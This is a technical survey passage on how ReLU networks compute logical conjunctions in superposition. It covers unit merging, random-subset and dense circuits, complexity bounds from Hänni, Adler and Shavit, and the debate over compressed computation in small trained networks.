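Experiments that merge similar units come closer to counting copies. In *Efficient and Flexible Method for Reducing Moderate-size Deep Neural Networks with Condensation*, Chen and Xu (2024) merged units in the first hidden layer of a network that simulates combustion whenever the units' cosine similarity exceeded a threshold.

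| Network | Merging threshold | Units in first hidden layer | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | none | 3,200 | 0.0228 |
| After one round of merging | 0.9 | 2,205 | 0.0169 |
| After a further round | 0.8 | 1,105 | 0.0145 |

The loss fell because they trained the network for another 5,000 steps after each round. The table therefore shows that 1,105 units are enough after retraining, but it doesn't show that the other 2,095 were duplicates. A threshold of 0.8 is also loose enough to merge the AND and OR units compared above. On an image classification task, the same method cut a network to 11.5 per cent of its original size, and accuracy fell to 94 per cent of its original value.

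In *Neuron merging via inverse-activation regression for post-training compression of sigmoid neural networks*, Kuniya and Ohkubo (2026) trained small image classifiers with 1,024 sigmoid units in each hidden layer, then compressed them without retraining. When they removed many units, merging similar units preserved far more accuracy than deleting the units with the smallest weights, and grouping units by their weights worked better than grouping them by their activations. This suggests that similar weights are better evidence than similar activations that units are interchangeable, at least in networks of this kind.

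Condensation varies between layers of a network. In their overview, Xu and colleagues report that a ResNet-18 image classifier has clear groups in its last convolutional layer but much weaker ones in its first. They describe condensation as a tendency and warn that merging units can harm a weakly condensed network. Oskin's transformer, a language model, has replicated operators in its first layer.

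A layer can also hold several copies of a whole representation without any two units being alike. *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks* (2021) found that random subsets of a wide final layer act as "clones" of the full layer, differing only by small, uncorrelated noise. To keep training accuracy near 100 per cent, a subset needs about 50 units for digit recognition, 100 for a ten-class image task and 200 for a hundred-class one, according to *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025). The distributed layer in the opening example has the same redundancy on a small scale. Its four units are all different, but either of two pairs is enough to read the conjunction. A search for matching units would miss this redundancy.

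### Reading a replicated conjunction

Copies make a conjunction easier to find. If 100 of a layer's 1,000 units compute it, a random sample of 20 units has about an 88 per cent chance of including at least one of them, compared with 2 per cent if only one unit computes it. If the copies have independent errors, averaging them also gives a more accurate reading than any single copy.

But copies make it harder to judge how much a conjunction matters. If 100 equal copies each contribute 1 per cent of the write, a ranking of units by individual effect would put every copy below an unrelated unit that contributes 2 per cent. Removing units one at a time can therefore miss a replicated conjunction altogether. Copies also have smaller activations when they share their weights in the way that keeps the weights smallest overall. With 100 copies, each reaches only 0.1 where a single unit would reach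 1, so a fixed activation cut-off could miss all of them.

Comparing units before removing any can reduce this problem. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) studied attention heads, which are larger components than units, in a transformer that classifies jets of particles. In the three most redundant pairs, as measured by removing both heads together, the heads' average outputs pointed in nearly the same direction, with cosine similarities of 0.90 to 0.95. Similarly, one can group ReLU units by their input weights and constants, then measure the effect of each group as a whole.

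## Many conjunctions on shared neurons

A unit can contribute to many conjunctions at once, unlike the units in a layer of copies, which all represent the same one. When few features are active at a time, this sharing can save a very large number of units. The usual test case is the Universal-AND task, which Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni (2024) introduced in *Toward A Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition*. A layer receives *m* features, of which at most *s* are active on any input, and must make the AND of every pair readable from its *d* units. Hänni and colleagues found a way to do this with far fewer units than the naive solution of one per pair.

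### The random-subset construction

The construction has three steps:

1. Connect each unit to each feature with probability *p*. A connection has weight 1, and all other weights are 0.
2. Give every unit the constant −1. Its output is then the number of its connected features that are active, minus one, or zero if none are active. The unit is on exactly when at least two of its features are active.
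3. To read the AND of two particular features, average the units that connect to both of them and ignore the rest.

If both features are active, each unit in the average outputs at least 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so the readout is also at least 1. If they are not both active, a unit in the average has a positive output only when other active features connect to it. This is rare if *p* is small and few features are active.

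With 1,000 features, 2,000 units and *p* = 0.1, each unit connects to about 100 features and therefore serves about 5,000 pairs. On average, 2,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 20 units serve each pair. When three features are active, the expected readout for a pair depends on how many of them belong to the pair.

| Active members of the pair | Other active features | Output of a unit that connects to both members | Expected readout |
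|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1, plus 1 if the other feature connects | 1.1 |
| One | 2 | Number of the others that connect | 0.2 |
| Neither | 3 | Number of the others that connect, minus 1, or 0 | 0.03 |

In the last row, a given unit outputs 1 if exactly two of the three other features connect to it, which has probability 0.027, and 2 if all three do, which has probability 0.001. Its expected output is 0.027 + 0.002, or about 0.03.

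This layer distributes each conjunction across many units. Suppose a unit connects to both "king" and "France". If it is off, there is no French king, as with some of the units in the opening example. If it is on, two of its roughly 100 features are active, but they could be any of about 5,000 pairs. Averaging 20 such units can identify the French king because an unrelated pair seldom turns on many of them at once.

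### Why some pairs come out worse

The table's figures are averages over all possible random wirings. A real layer has one wiring, in which some pairs do worse than average. If a pair has exactly 20 units and only one of its members is active, its readout is at least 0.5 about one time in 200. With three active features, 2,991 pairs have exactly one active member. If they all had 20 units, about 15 of them would have readouts of at least 0.5 on a typical input, which has only three true conjunctions.

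A cut-off just below 1 would remove most of these false alarms without missing any true conjunctions, since their readout is never below 1. But the number of units per pair also varies, and about 34 of the 499,500 pairs would have five units or fewer. For a pair with five units, about 995,000 possible three-feature inputs contain exactly one of its two features. The readout is 1 or more on roughly 1,600 of these inputs, so no cut-off is right on every input.

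A guarantee for every pair on every input therefore needs a wider layer. Adding units while keeping *p* at 0.1 makes the readouts less variable, but the expected readout with one active member stays at 0.2, because each of the other active features still connects to a tenth of the pair's units. So *p* must fall as the layer grows. With 8,000 units and *p* = 0.05, each pair still has about 20 units, but that expected readout falls to 0.1. False readings of 0.5 or more drop from about 15 per input to about 0.06, again assuming 20 units for every pair. The layer still has fewer than 2 per cent of the units the naive solution needs.

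### Separable features and accurate readouts

Hänni and colleagues call a feature ε-linearly represented if some weighted sum of activations is within ε of the feature's true value on every input. The usual standard, linear separability, requires only that some weighted sum is always higher when the feature is present than when it is absent.

Separability is much weaker. Suppose a readout ranges from 0 to 0.9 when a feature is absent and from 1 to 1.1 when it is present. A cut-off between 0.9 and 1 classifies every input correctly. But even after the best rescaling and shift, the readout can be off by 0.45 from the true value of 0 or 1. A threshold unit that adds two such readouts could be off by as much as 0.9, which is too large an error for computing an AND.

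Hänni and colleagues illustrate the problem with two numbers, *x* and *y*, between −1 and 1. One feature is present when *x* is positive and the other when *y* is positive. Both features are linearly separable, but *x* = 0.001 and *x* = −0.001 are on opposite sides of the first feature's boundary and produce nearly identical activations. A ReLU layer can magnify a difference only by a limited factor, and inputs on opposite sides of the boundary can be arbitrarily close, so no layer can give a readout near 1 everywhere on one side and near 0 everywhere on the other.

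One ReLU layer can make the AND linearly separable in this example, contrary to their conclusion that none can. The smaller of *x* and *y* is positive exactly when both are, and it equals *x* − ReLU(*x* − *y*), which a readout of one ReLU layer can compute. But the gap between "present" and "absent" is still arbitrarily small after that layer, so the next layer has the same difficulty.

### How many units the guarantee needs

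In the simplest version of the task, each feature has its own input coordinate. Hänni and colleagues set *p* to log²*m*/√*d*, so the expected number of units per pair is *dp*² = log⁴*m*, regardless of the layer's width. The chance that another active feature connects to one of those units falls as 1/√*d*. For a fixed number of active features, they bound the worst error by a multiple of log⁴*m*/√*d*, so a width proportional to log⁸*m*/ε² is enough to keep every readout within ε. This width depends on the number of features only through its logarithm, but halving ε quadruples it, as in the step from 2,000 to 8,000 units above.

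The construction also extends to longer conjunctions. For an AND of *n* features, the constant becomes −*n* + 1 and *p* must be larger. In a layer of 2,000 units with *p* = 0.215, any three features share about 20 units. Readouts can also combine ANDs into other logical functions. For example, *a* OR *b* equals *a* + *b* − (*a* AND *b*), so a readout can recover an OR from the layer even though no single ReLU unit computes it exactly.

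The inputs may themselves be in superposition, so every reading of a feature picks up interference. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, calculate the minimum interference. For *F* features in *d* dimensions, with each readout scaled to give 1 for its own feature, the root-mean-square interference from another feature is at least √((*F* − *d*)/(*d*(*F* − 1))). This minimum is ½ for three features in a plane, as in the 120-degree example, and about 0.01 for a million features in 10,000 dimensions. Randomly chosen directions come very close to it, so a better arrangement can reduce the average interference only slightly.

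Small reading errors matter because each unit adds up many features, about 100 in the 2,000-unit layer. If each reading has a random error of about 0.05, the total is typically off by 0.5, half the difference between one active feature and two.

For superposed inputs, Hänni and colleagues state a theorem that gives a width of √*m*/ε², ignoring powers of log *m*. Their abstract gives a larger figure, *m*^(2/3), and a rough estimate for the construction they sketch supports it. If the input also has *d* dimensions, a unit adds about *pm* readings, each with a random error of about 1/√*d*, so its total error is about √(*pm*/*d*). Since *p* is about 1/√*d*, this equals √*m*/*d*^(3/4), which is small only when *d* is well above *m*^(2/3). For a million features, the two widths are 1,000 and 10,000 units, ignoring logarithmic factors and ε.

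### Error-correcting layers

An AND layer passes its errors to the next. If every layer doubled the error, an initial error of 0.001 would exceed 1 after ten layers. Hänni and colleagues therefore separate successive AND layers with an error-correcting layer, which re-encodes the same features with less error.

The error-correcting layer assigns each feature a random set of coordinates, each with a random sign (+1 or −1). It reads each feature's value from the incoming activations, multiplies the feature's signs by that value, and adds the results to its coordinates. Without errors, every coordinate would then be a whole number. The layer restores these whole numbers by rounding each coordinate to the nearest integer from −2 to 2, using a staircase function made of ReLUs. The first step of the staircase is 3(ReLU(*x* − 1/3) − ReLU(*x* − 2/3)), which is 0 for any *x* below 1/3 and 1 for any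 *x* above 2/3, so 0.2 becomes exactly 0 and 0.9 becomes exactly 1.

Rounding removes the incoming errors completely if they add up to less than 1/3 on each coordinate. It can still fail where three or more active features share a coordinate, since their signs may add up to more than 2. Such collisions are rare when few features are active. The remaining error is about 1/√*d* and comes mostly from overlaps between the features' sets of coordinates.

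A network can imitate a Boolean circuit with many layers by alternating AND layers with error-correcting layers. For a circuit with *m* gates per layer and at most *s* of them on at any time, Hänni and colleagues give a width of *m*^(2/3)*s*², again ignoring logarithms. The network needs twice as many layers as the circuit. The guarantee holds for all but a negligible fraction of the inputs on which the circuit stays sparse. The argument is less complete than the one for a single layer, because the main text only sketches it and parts of the appendix are still notes.

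Trained models may do something similar. In 2023, Heimersheim and Mendel reported that small changes to the activations of GPT-2 Small, an early language model, barely affect its output. Hänni and colleagues cite this result but call it only weak evidence for error correction.

### Storing features and computing them

The unit counts in the Universal-AND results exclude the readouts, which need a separate list of weights for each pair. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, consider a harder task. The network receives its inputs in superposition and must compute a given list of *m*′ ANDs, then write the results, in the order the list specifies, into a compact code that the next layer can use.

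Storing the results takes little space. If two features out of a million are active, 39 bits are enough to identify them. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma implies that a number of dimensions proportional to log *m*′ can hold *m*′ features and let a linear readout recover each one, provided that only a few are active.

Computing these features takes far more units than storing them, because the network's parameters have to specify which feature each output computes. A million outputs have 1,000,000! possible orders, and an architecture that can produce any of them needs a different parameter setting for each, which takes about 18.5 million bits. For *m*′ outputs, the number of bits grows as *m*′ log *m*′. A network with a fixed number of *d* × *d* weight matrices and a fixed number of bits per weight has a number of bits proportional to *d*², so its width must be at least proportional to √(*m*′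 log *m*′). This means *d* units can compute at most about *d*²/log *d* such features, although *d* dimensions can store exponentially many.

The lower bound holds even if the network is wrong on a fixed fraction of its test inputs, as long as that fraction is below one half. Adler and Shavit use one test input for each AND on the list, with only that AND's two features active. If the test inputs instead covered all pairs of features and the list were short, almost every input would make all the ANDs false, and a network that always output "absent" would be right nearly every time.

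This bound applies to an architecture that must be able to compute any list in the family. Shi and colleagues point out that a network built for one particular list can be smaller, so the much narrower Universal-AND layer does not contradict the bound. The Universal-AND task always requires every pair, and the separate readouts determine which result is which. If the list contained every pair and the order of the outputs didn't matter, only one list would be possible, and the counting argument would give no lower bound.

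Adler and Shavit also construct networks that come close to their lower bound. Their simplest method suits features that appear in only a few ANDs. Suppose the layer of 2,000 units has to compute 500 ANDs, with each of the 1,000 features used once. Each AND gets a random set of 20 units, and its two features connect to exactly those units. Two active features from different ANDs share only 0.2 units on average. The random-subset construction turns on far more units by accident because any two features share 20.

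Adler and Shavit call these sets output channels, and they call the random-subset wiring input channels. Output channels lose their advantage when a feature takes part in many ANDs. With ten ANDs, a feature needs about 200 units, the same as in the random-subset layer. Adler and Shavit therefore use output channels for pairs in which each feature appears in at most *m*′^(1/4) ANDs, which is about 32 for a million outputs. They use input channels when both features exceed that limit, and combine the two methods when only one does.

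The resulting networks need at most a constant multiple of √*m*′ log *m*′ units. They restore every value to exactly 0 or 1 after each step, so errors never build up. Random wiring occasionally fails, but the builder can test every pair of active inputs and draw new random wiring if a test fails.

The construction assumes at most two active inputs. Allowing *v* active inputs multiplies the resources it needs by about *v*2^*v* log *m*. For ten active inputs, *v*2^*v* alone is 10,240.

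The table gives the bounds for each family of tasks. It leaves out constant factors and, where marked, powers of the logarithm.

| Task | Source | Active features | Units or dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store *m*′ features | Adler and Shavit | A fixed number | log *m*′ is enough |
| AND of every pair, separate inputs | Hänni and colleagues | A fixed number | log⁸*m*/ε² is enough |
| AND of every pair, superposed inputs | Hänni and colleagues | A fixed number | √*m*/ε² in the theorem, *m*^(2/3) in the abstract (logarithms omitted) |
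| Many-layered circuit with *m* gates per layer | Hänni and colleagues | At most *s* throughout | *m*^(2/3)*s*² is enough (logarithms omitted) |
| Any ordered list of *m*′ ANDs | Adler and Shavit | At most two | √*m*′ log *m*′ is enough |
| Any ordered list of *m*′ ANDs | Adler and Shavit | Two | At least √(*m*′ log *m*′), with fixed depth and precision |

### How far the theorems reach

These bounds describe how width grows as the number of features becomes very large, and they can be useless as estimates for a particular network. Shi and colleagues note that for a million features, log⁸*m* is about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ with logarithms to base 2. That is a twentieth of the 5 × 10¹¹ units the naive solution needs, but dividing by ε² with ε = 0.1 raises it to 2.5 × 10¹², five times the naive solution's width. The theorem fixes neither the base of the logarithm nor the constant in front, and with natural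 logarithms log⁸*m* would be 1.3 × 10⁹.

The formula for *p* also fails at small sizes. For 1,000 features and 2,000 units, log²*m*/√*d* is greater than 1, so it cannot be a probability. The worked example avoids this by choosing *p* directly. It shows that the mechanism can work for most pairs at a modest size, but the theorem guarantees this for all pairs only at much larger sizes.

In *The Ball and the Box*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give more precise figures for a related task, counting the dimensions of a vector rather than the units that read it. The vector stores *m* features along random directions, with *k* of them active, and each pair of features has its own threshold unit. The unit adds its readings of the two features, which gives about 0, 1 or 2, and is on if the total exceeds 1.5. If log *k* is much smaller than log *m*, all the outputs are correct with high probability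 once the vector has about 8*k* log *m* dimensions, using natural logarithms.

Making the expected number of wrong outputs vanish takes twice as many dimensions, because pairs share features. One unusually bad reading can spoil many outputs at once, so a few rare failures dominate the average. Raising the cut-off towards 2 reduces the two requirements to 2*k* log *m* and 4*k* log *m*, because pairs with one active member greatly outnumber pairs with two. For ten active features among a million, the more detailed versions of the four formulas give between about 1,400 and 2,600 dimensions. These formulas are also exact only in the limit, but the sizes they give are far more plausible for a real network's activations. The scheme still needs 5 × 10¹¹ units to compute every pair.

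All of these constructions depend on sparsity. In the 2,000-unit layer, increasing the number of active features from three to ten raises the expected readout for a pair with one active member from 0.2 to 0.9, close to the 1.1 expected for a true conjunction when three features are active. A single cut-off will therefore often fail if the number of active features varies between inputs. Hänni and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how many of a real model's features are sparse. They also assume that each feature is either present or absent, whereas a real feature may take a range of values.

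They expect networks that rely heavily on superposition to have few sparse features readable from one or a few units. But they prove only that suitable weights exist, not that training finds them. Random, untrained layers can also make every pairwise AND readable if they are wide enough. The networks that *Compressed Computation* (2025) trained on the Universal-AND task learned dense circuits instead of the sparse wiring described here.

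## What small networks learn when trained on conjunctions

The random-subset construction shows that a narrow layer can compute every pairwise AND, but gradient training may produce quite different weights. In *Compressed Computation*, Adam Newgas trained small networks on the Universal-AND task to see which weights they learn.

### A dense circuit for every pair

The main setting has 1,000 hidden ReLU units and 100 inputs, of which exactly three are active. A second layer of trained weights reads the AND of each pair of inputs from the hidden units. There are 4,950 pairs, so the hidden layer has about one unit for every five pairs.

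On any input, both members are active in only 3 of these pairs, so a network that always output "absent" would be right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Newgas removed this shortcut by weighting the errors so that pairs with two, one and no active members counted equally.

After training, each hidden unit had only two distinct input weights. Typical values were 0.1 for three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the other quarter, so a unit's weights averaged close to zero. The assignment of weights to inputs looked random and differed from unit to unit. Neither weight was near zero, so every unit responded to every input. Every unit also contributed to every output. This pattern appeared at almost every width. Training did not produce a separate detector for each pair, even when the layer had enough units to do so.

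For any pair of inputs, the units fall into four classes according to their weights on those two inputs. The table gives each class's output when no other input is active and the unit's constant is 0.05.

| Class | Weights on the pair | Share of units | Neither active | Only second | Only first | Both active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1, 0.1 | 56% | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| B1 | 0.1, −0.25 | 19% | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
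| B2 | −0.25, 0.1 | 19% | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −0.25, −0.25 | 6% | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4(A + C − B1 − B2) | | | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If a weight is positive with probability *p*, the shares are *p*² for A, *p*(1 − *p*) for each B class and (1 − *p*)² for C. (The paper prints *p*(1 − *p*) for C, but the shares would then add up to more than 1 here.)

The AND in the last row comes entirely from the ReLU. Without it, the outputs of A and C would always have the same sum as those of B1 and B2, so the combination would be 0 for every input. When both features are active, the ReLU sets B1, B2 and C to zero, and only A's output remains.

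On average, the third active input doesn't prevent this from working. With these weights and exactly three active inputs, a unit outputs 0.35 if all three have the positive weight, and 0 otherwise. Each unit is therefore on when none of a random quarter of the inputs is active. If both members of the pair are active, only class A units can be on, and about three quarters of them are, so the combination equals 4 × 0.75 × 0.35 = 1.05. If one member or neither is active, the class averages cancel and the expected value is 0. In a layer of 1,000 units, random wiring adds a typical error of about 0.03 when both members are active, 0.06 when one is and 0.12 when neither is.

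The same first-layer units can give OR or any other function of two inputs if the readout weights change, so nothing in the first layer is specific to AND. Three inputs divide the units into eight classes, from which a readout can build three-way functions, though with larger errors. When Newgas froze the first layer at random values and trained only the readout, a similar pattern of readout weights appeared. Two-valued weights improve the loss over other random weights only by a constant factor. The weights that single out "king and France" are therefore in the readout, and the hidden layer mostly supplies a varied set of nonlinear responses.

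### Noise, width and weight decay

Newgas explains the preference for dense wiring by estimating the variance of each circuit's readout (the average squared size of its random error). With *m* inputs, *s* of them active, and *d* units, the variance is *s*/(√*d* log²*m*) for the random-subset circuit and *s*²/*d* for the dense one, up to constant factors.

Quadrupling the width divides the variance by four in the dense circuit but only by two in the sparse one. This is because the dense circuit gains more units to average over for every pair, while in the sparse circuit the number of units per pair stays the same and each unit only becomes somewhat less noisy.

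By this estimate, the dense circuit outperforms the sparse one in very wide layers if *s* grows more slowly than √*d*/log²*m*. The estimate doesn't establish which is better at the size of the experiment. For 100 inputs and 1,000 units, √*d*/log²*m* is only about 1.5 with natural logarithms, which is less than the three active inputs used. The estimate also assumes that the ReLU reduces the noise by the same factor in both circuits, but with three active inputs it silences about 97 per cent of the units in a sparse layer with *p* = 0.1 and only 58 per cent in the dense layer.

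Systematic error may matter more than noise here. When only one member of a pair is active, the correct output is 0, but the sparse readout with *p* = 0.1 averages 0.2, while the dense readout averages 0. This advantage comes from using readout weights of both signs, so a sparse layer could get it too by subtracting the outputs of units that connect to only one member.

Weight decay also favours spreading a readout over many units, because it penalises the sum of squared weights. Reading a value from one unit with a weight of 1 adds 1 to that sum, while averaging 100 units with weights of 0.01 adds only 0.01. When a layer copies a single AND unit, the copies' input weights cancel out this reduction. In the Universal-AND network, all 4,950 readouts share the same input weights, so spreading each readout over more units adds little to the penalty.

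Newgas argues for this effect but doesn't report a comparison run without weight decay, so the size of the effect is unknown. The effect also differs from condensation because the units of the dense circuit keep their different random patterns.

### When too many inputs are active

The dense circuit needs sparse inputs. Once about ten of the 100 inputs were active, training began to produce simpler solutions, particularly in layers with no more units than inputs. Some networks output roughly 0.4 × (*a* + *b*) for each pair instead of computing AND, which gives 0.4 when one member is active and 0.8 when both are. This is the multiple of *a* + *b* with the lowest squared error when pairs with zero, one and two active members count equally. In other networks, the first-layer weights barely changed, and only the readout learned.

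Noise explains the breakdown. The four classes differ by fixed amounts in their total input, while the noise from other active inputs grows as √*s*. As *s* rises, the classes respond more and more alike, so the readout needs larger weights to tell them apart, and these also amplify the noise. With 50 active inputs and 100 units, class C had disappeared.

### Reading a formula from the signs of the weights

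A network that needs only a few conjunctions can organise its first layer around them. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) trained networks to evaluate a single logical formula in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*. Their simplest network had 16 inputs, 16 hidden ReLU units and one output. The formula was an OR of eight ANDs that used each input once, beginning (*x*₃ AND *x*₁₁) OR (*x*₉ AND *x*₁₃). Each of the 30,000 training inputs had two to six variables switched on, and the formula was equally likely to be true or false. They used cross-entropy loss, which is higher when the network gives the correct answer less probability.

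Sorting the hidden units by the sign of their output weight revealed a pattern in weights that otherwise looked disordered. In units with positive output weights, the two inputs of each AND had almost identical weights. In some of these units, both weights were positive and a negative constant made the unit compute a soft version of AND. Adler and colleagues call this set of units the conjunction's feature channel code.

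The code for *x*₃ AND *x*₁₁ had six units, the code for *x*₉ AND *x*₁₃ had four, and the two codes shared two units. One unit took part in four different codes, so its activation alone could not identify a conjunction, but the whole code could. The inputs *x*₃ and *x*₁₁ shared six positive units, while *x*₃ and *x*₄, which belong to different ANDs, shared only two.

In units with negative output weights, the weights on the two inputs of an AND tended to have opposite signs. Such a unit is on when one input is present without the other, and it pushes the output towards "false". Units 3 and 4 of the distributed layer in the opening example work the same way.

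This regularity makes it possible to recover the formula without running the network. Adler and colleagues took the absolute value of every first-layer weight and, for each input, found the other input whose weights correlated most strongly with its own across the units. Using absolute values means that matching signs and opposite signs both count as evidence of a pair. They tested ten random formulas at each of several network sizes. When the network had enough training data to generalise well, the method recovered nearly every pairing. The method applies only to two-part ANDs of this kind.

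The conjunctions in the weights can differ from those in the formula as written. When the formula was an AND of ORs, such as (*x*₃ OR *x*₁₁) AND (*x*₉ OR *x*₁₂), the network learned an equivalent version. Its hidden units detected when both inputs to an OR were absent, which made the output false.

Another network, with 128 inputs and 128 hidden units, learned to detect four consecutive 1s in a string. It represented each possible position of the run with a code of about 13 hidden units on average. The training labels recorded only whether a run was present, but a hand-built decoder that used the codes identified exactly the right positions on 83 per cent of inputs. When used only to detect whether a run was present, the decoder missed 7.7 per cent of the strings with a run, while the network missed 1.7 per cent. The codes therefore account for much of what the network does, though the decoder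 ignored the units with negative output weights.

### How many conjunctions fit

The 16-unit network had enough units to represent each of its eight ANDs in a separate one, but training produced overlapping codes. Adler and colleagues suggest that overlapping solutions far outnumber separate ones, so gradient descent is more likely to reach an overlapping one. They have not tested this hypothesis.

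To find the limit, they trained networks on ANDs of four variables out of 32, increasing the number of ANDs from 2 to 64. They then looked for units with a positive output weight and positive input weights on all four variables of an AND. With 64 hidden units and four ANDs, about 14 units had this pattern for each AND. Random signs would have produced about 2, because roughly 32 units had positive output weights and 1 in 16 of those would have had all four input weights positive by chance.

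Errors began to build up when the number of ANDs reached the number of hidden units. Adler and colleagues explain this by counting the patterns of weights a layer can hold. In a layer of 32 units, about 16 have positive output weights. About half of each one's 32 input weights are positive, which is enough for four patterns of four weights each. The layer therefore has room for about 64 patterns, or two for each of 32 ANDs, and the trained networks reached almost exactly that number. More positive weights would make room for more patterns, but a unit with only positive weights cannot distinguish between four variables from the same AND and four from different ANDs.

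These networks shared units heavily but did not compute more conjunctions than they had units. The count ignores overlap between patterns, which matters more for shorter ANDs. Networks trained on two-variable ANDs could handle many more. Adler and Shavit's earlier construction also needs far fewer units than ANDs when each AND has two variables and the inputs are sparse. The limit therefore seems specific to this kind of code and training, not to ReLU layers in general.

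The units with positive output weights did not eliminate the error on their own. In a 32-unit network with four ANDs, their patterns had settled by the second pass through the training data, but the error was still high. It disappeared only later, as the units with negative output weights became better at detecting incomplete ANDs.

### Why the two codes differ

The layers in the two studies compute the AND of a pair in nearly the same way, although one has random weights for every input and the other has matched weights for each pair. Units whose two weights have the same sign count in favour of the AND, and units whose weights have opposite signs count against it. In the dense circuit, that means adding A and C and subtracting B1 and B2.

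The number of readouts explains much of the difference. In the Universal-AND network, each pair has its own readout weights, so the same unit can count in favour of one pair and against another, and random signs on the input weights are good enough. The formula network has one output, so each unit has a single output weight that applies to all eight ANDs. A unit with a positive output weight helps with all eight only if the signs of its input weights match within every pair, and training produced this arrangement. It could not work in the Universal-AND task, where every input belongs to 99 pairs, because matching an input's weights to those of all its partners would leave the layer unable to distinguish between inputs.

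Networks with a few outputs fall in between. Adler and colleagues trained a 32-unit layer on two formulas at once, each with eight four-variable ANDs. Some units coded for the first formula, some for the second, and 12 had negative weights to both outputs. The network got both answers right on 97.3 per cent of test inputs. With three formulas the figure was 95.05 per cent. With four, there were as many ANDs as units, and the error rate rose to about a third. Dividing the units among the outputs would not work for 4,950 outputs.

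The loss and the data may also contribute. Newgas penalised every output's distance from 0 or 1, which favours averaging away small errors, whereas cross-entropy mainly requires the total to be well on the correct side of a threshold. The mix of examples matters too, since Adler and colleagues found very few units with negative output weights when 90 per cent of the training examples were true. Width is a less likely cause, because the dense circuit appeared at almost every width. Neither study tested the other's task with its own loss, so these influences are hard to separate.

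### The dispute over compressed computation

Researchers also disagree about whether training ever leads a network to compute more nonlinear functions than it has units. The functions in this dispute are elementwise ReLUs rather than ANDs, so each output depends on a single input and the network never has to combine two features. The dispute is relevant to conjunctions only because it shows what leads a trained network to use the same units for several functions.

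In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 hidden units to output *x* + ReLU(*x*) for each of 100 sparse inputs between −1 and 1. A skip connection carries the inputs past the hidden layer, so the hidden units only need to compute the ReLU term. A naive solution gives 50 inputs one unit each and leaves the other 50 without one. An input without a unit has an average squared error of 1/6 when it is active, so the average over all inputs is 1/12, or about 0.083.

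The trained network beat this baseline and used combinations of units for all 100 inputs. Braun and colleagues called this "compressed computation" rather than computation in superposition because they suspected that the solution depended less on sparsity than it should.

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to the skip connection. The network first maps its inputs to random directions in 1,000 dimensions. These directions are only nearly perpendicular, so the skip connection leaks some of each input into the other outputs, typically about 0.03 of its value. The hidden layer has to correct these leaks as well as compute the ReLUs, so its effective target is ReLU(*x*) + *Mx*, where the matrix *M* contains the corrections.

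When Bhagat and colleagues set the mixing matrix *M* to zero, the network no longer beat the naive solution on sparse inputs. A network trained with *M* lost its advantage as soon as they continued its training without *M*. When they replaced *M* with random matrices, the loss fell as the entries grew to about 0.03, then rose for larger entries. The units' input and output weights also lay mostly in the 50-dimensional subspace where *M* has positive eigenvalues.

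The extra task probably reduces the total error because the 100 inputs share 50 units and so leak into one another's outputs anyway, and the mixing term makes part of that leakage correct. Consistent with this, the entries of *M* correlated strongly with the linear map formed by the network's input and output weights. But the full mechanism remains unclear. A network that Bhagat and colleagues built from *M* alone beat the naive solution but did not match the trained network, and Shi and colleagues note that the reported curves come from single runs without error bars.

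### A higher loss exponent

In *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the skip connection, which also removed the mixing term. When they trained the network on squared error, it computed only 50 of the 100 functions. When they used the fourth power of the error instead, it computed all 100 about equally well.

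A higher exponent in the loss penalises large errors more heavily relative to moderate ones. Suppose a network can either share, with an error of 0.8 on every output, or drop half the outputs, with an error of 1 on those and 0 on the rest. The average squared error is 0.64 for sharing and 0.5 for dropping half, so dropping half gives the lower loss. With fourth powers, the averages are 0.41 and 0.5, so sharing does. In the experiments, every exponent tested from 2.5 to 8 produced a shared solution.

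The shared solution is a sparse binary code. Each input has large positive weights, about 0.34, on five to seven of the 50 units, and weights near −0.02 on the rest. Each unit serves 10 to 12 inputs. The readout is close to a scaled pseudoinverse of the input weights, roughly the linear map that best undoes them. To test whether the choice of units identifies the input, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved the activations produced by one input onto another input's units. In every pair they tested, the largest output was then the one for the second input.

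They also rebuilt the network from a binary code and three numbers, namely the large weight, the small weight and the scale of the readout.

| Network | Fourth-power loss relative to the trained network |
|---|---|
| Trained network | 1.00 |
| Three numbers, trained code | 1.13 |
| Three numbers, designed code with small overlaps | 1.12 |
| Three numbers, random code | 1.90 |
| Naive solution | about 28 |

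A good code therefore needs small overlaps, but the exact assignment of units hardly matters. Even the trained network limits interference by scaling down its outputs, which reach only about 81 per cent of the correct value when one input is active.

Each input uses about 11 per cent of the units, close to the 10 per cent in the 2,000-unit random-subset layer. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim think the network is probably an instance of the random sparse codes that Hänni and colleagues proposed, though they note that the match isn't exact. The network's units have no negative constant, so one positive input is enough to turn them on, and they do not detect pairs.

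*Neural Networks Learn Bloom Filters* (Gibson, 2026) describes a small ReLU network that also learns a sparse binary code when trained to report which of its inputs are active, whatever their size. The network behaves like a Bloom filter, a data structure that assigns several bits to each item and counts the item as present when all of those bits are on. Checking for an item therefore means computing an AND over units, although the task doesn't involve conjunctions of inputs.

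Squared error doesn't always prevent sharing. Newgas trained the Universal-AND network with a root-mean-square loss, and every unit still served every pair, probably because sharing adds much less error in that network. If its 1,000 units computed 1,000 pairs perfectly and the readout gave the best constant answer for the other 3,950, the mean squared error would be about 0.18, with the three kinds of pair weighted equally. The typical errors calculated above for the dense circuit give less than 0.01, so sharing produces a much lower squared error. The ReLU network had only half a unit per input, compared with ten in the Universal-AND network, and the exponent in its loss determined whether training shared units or dropped functions.

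## What a probe for a conjunction shows

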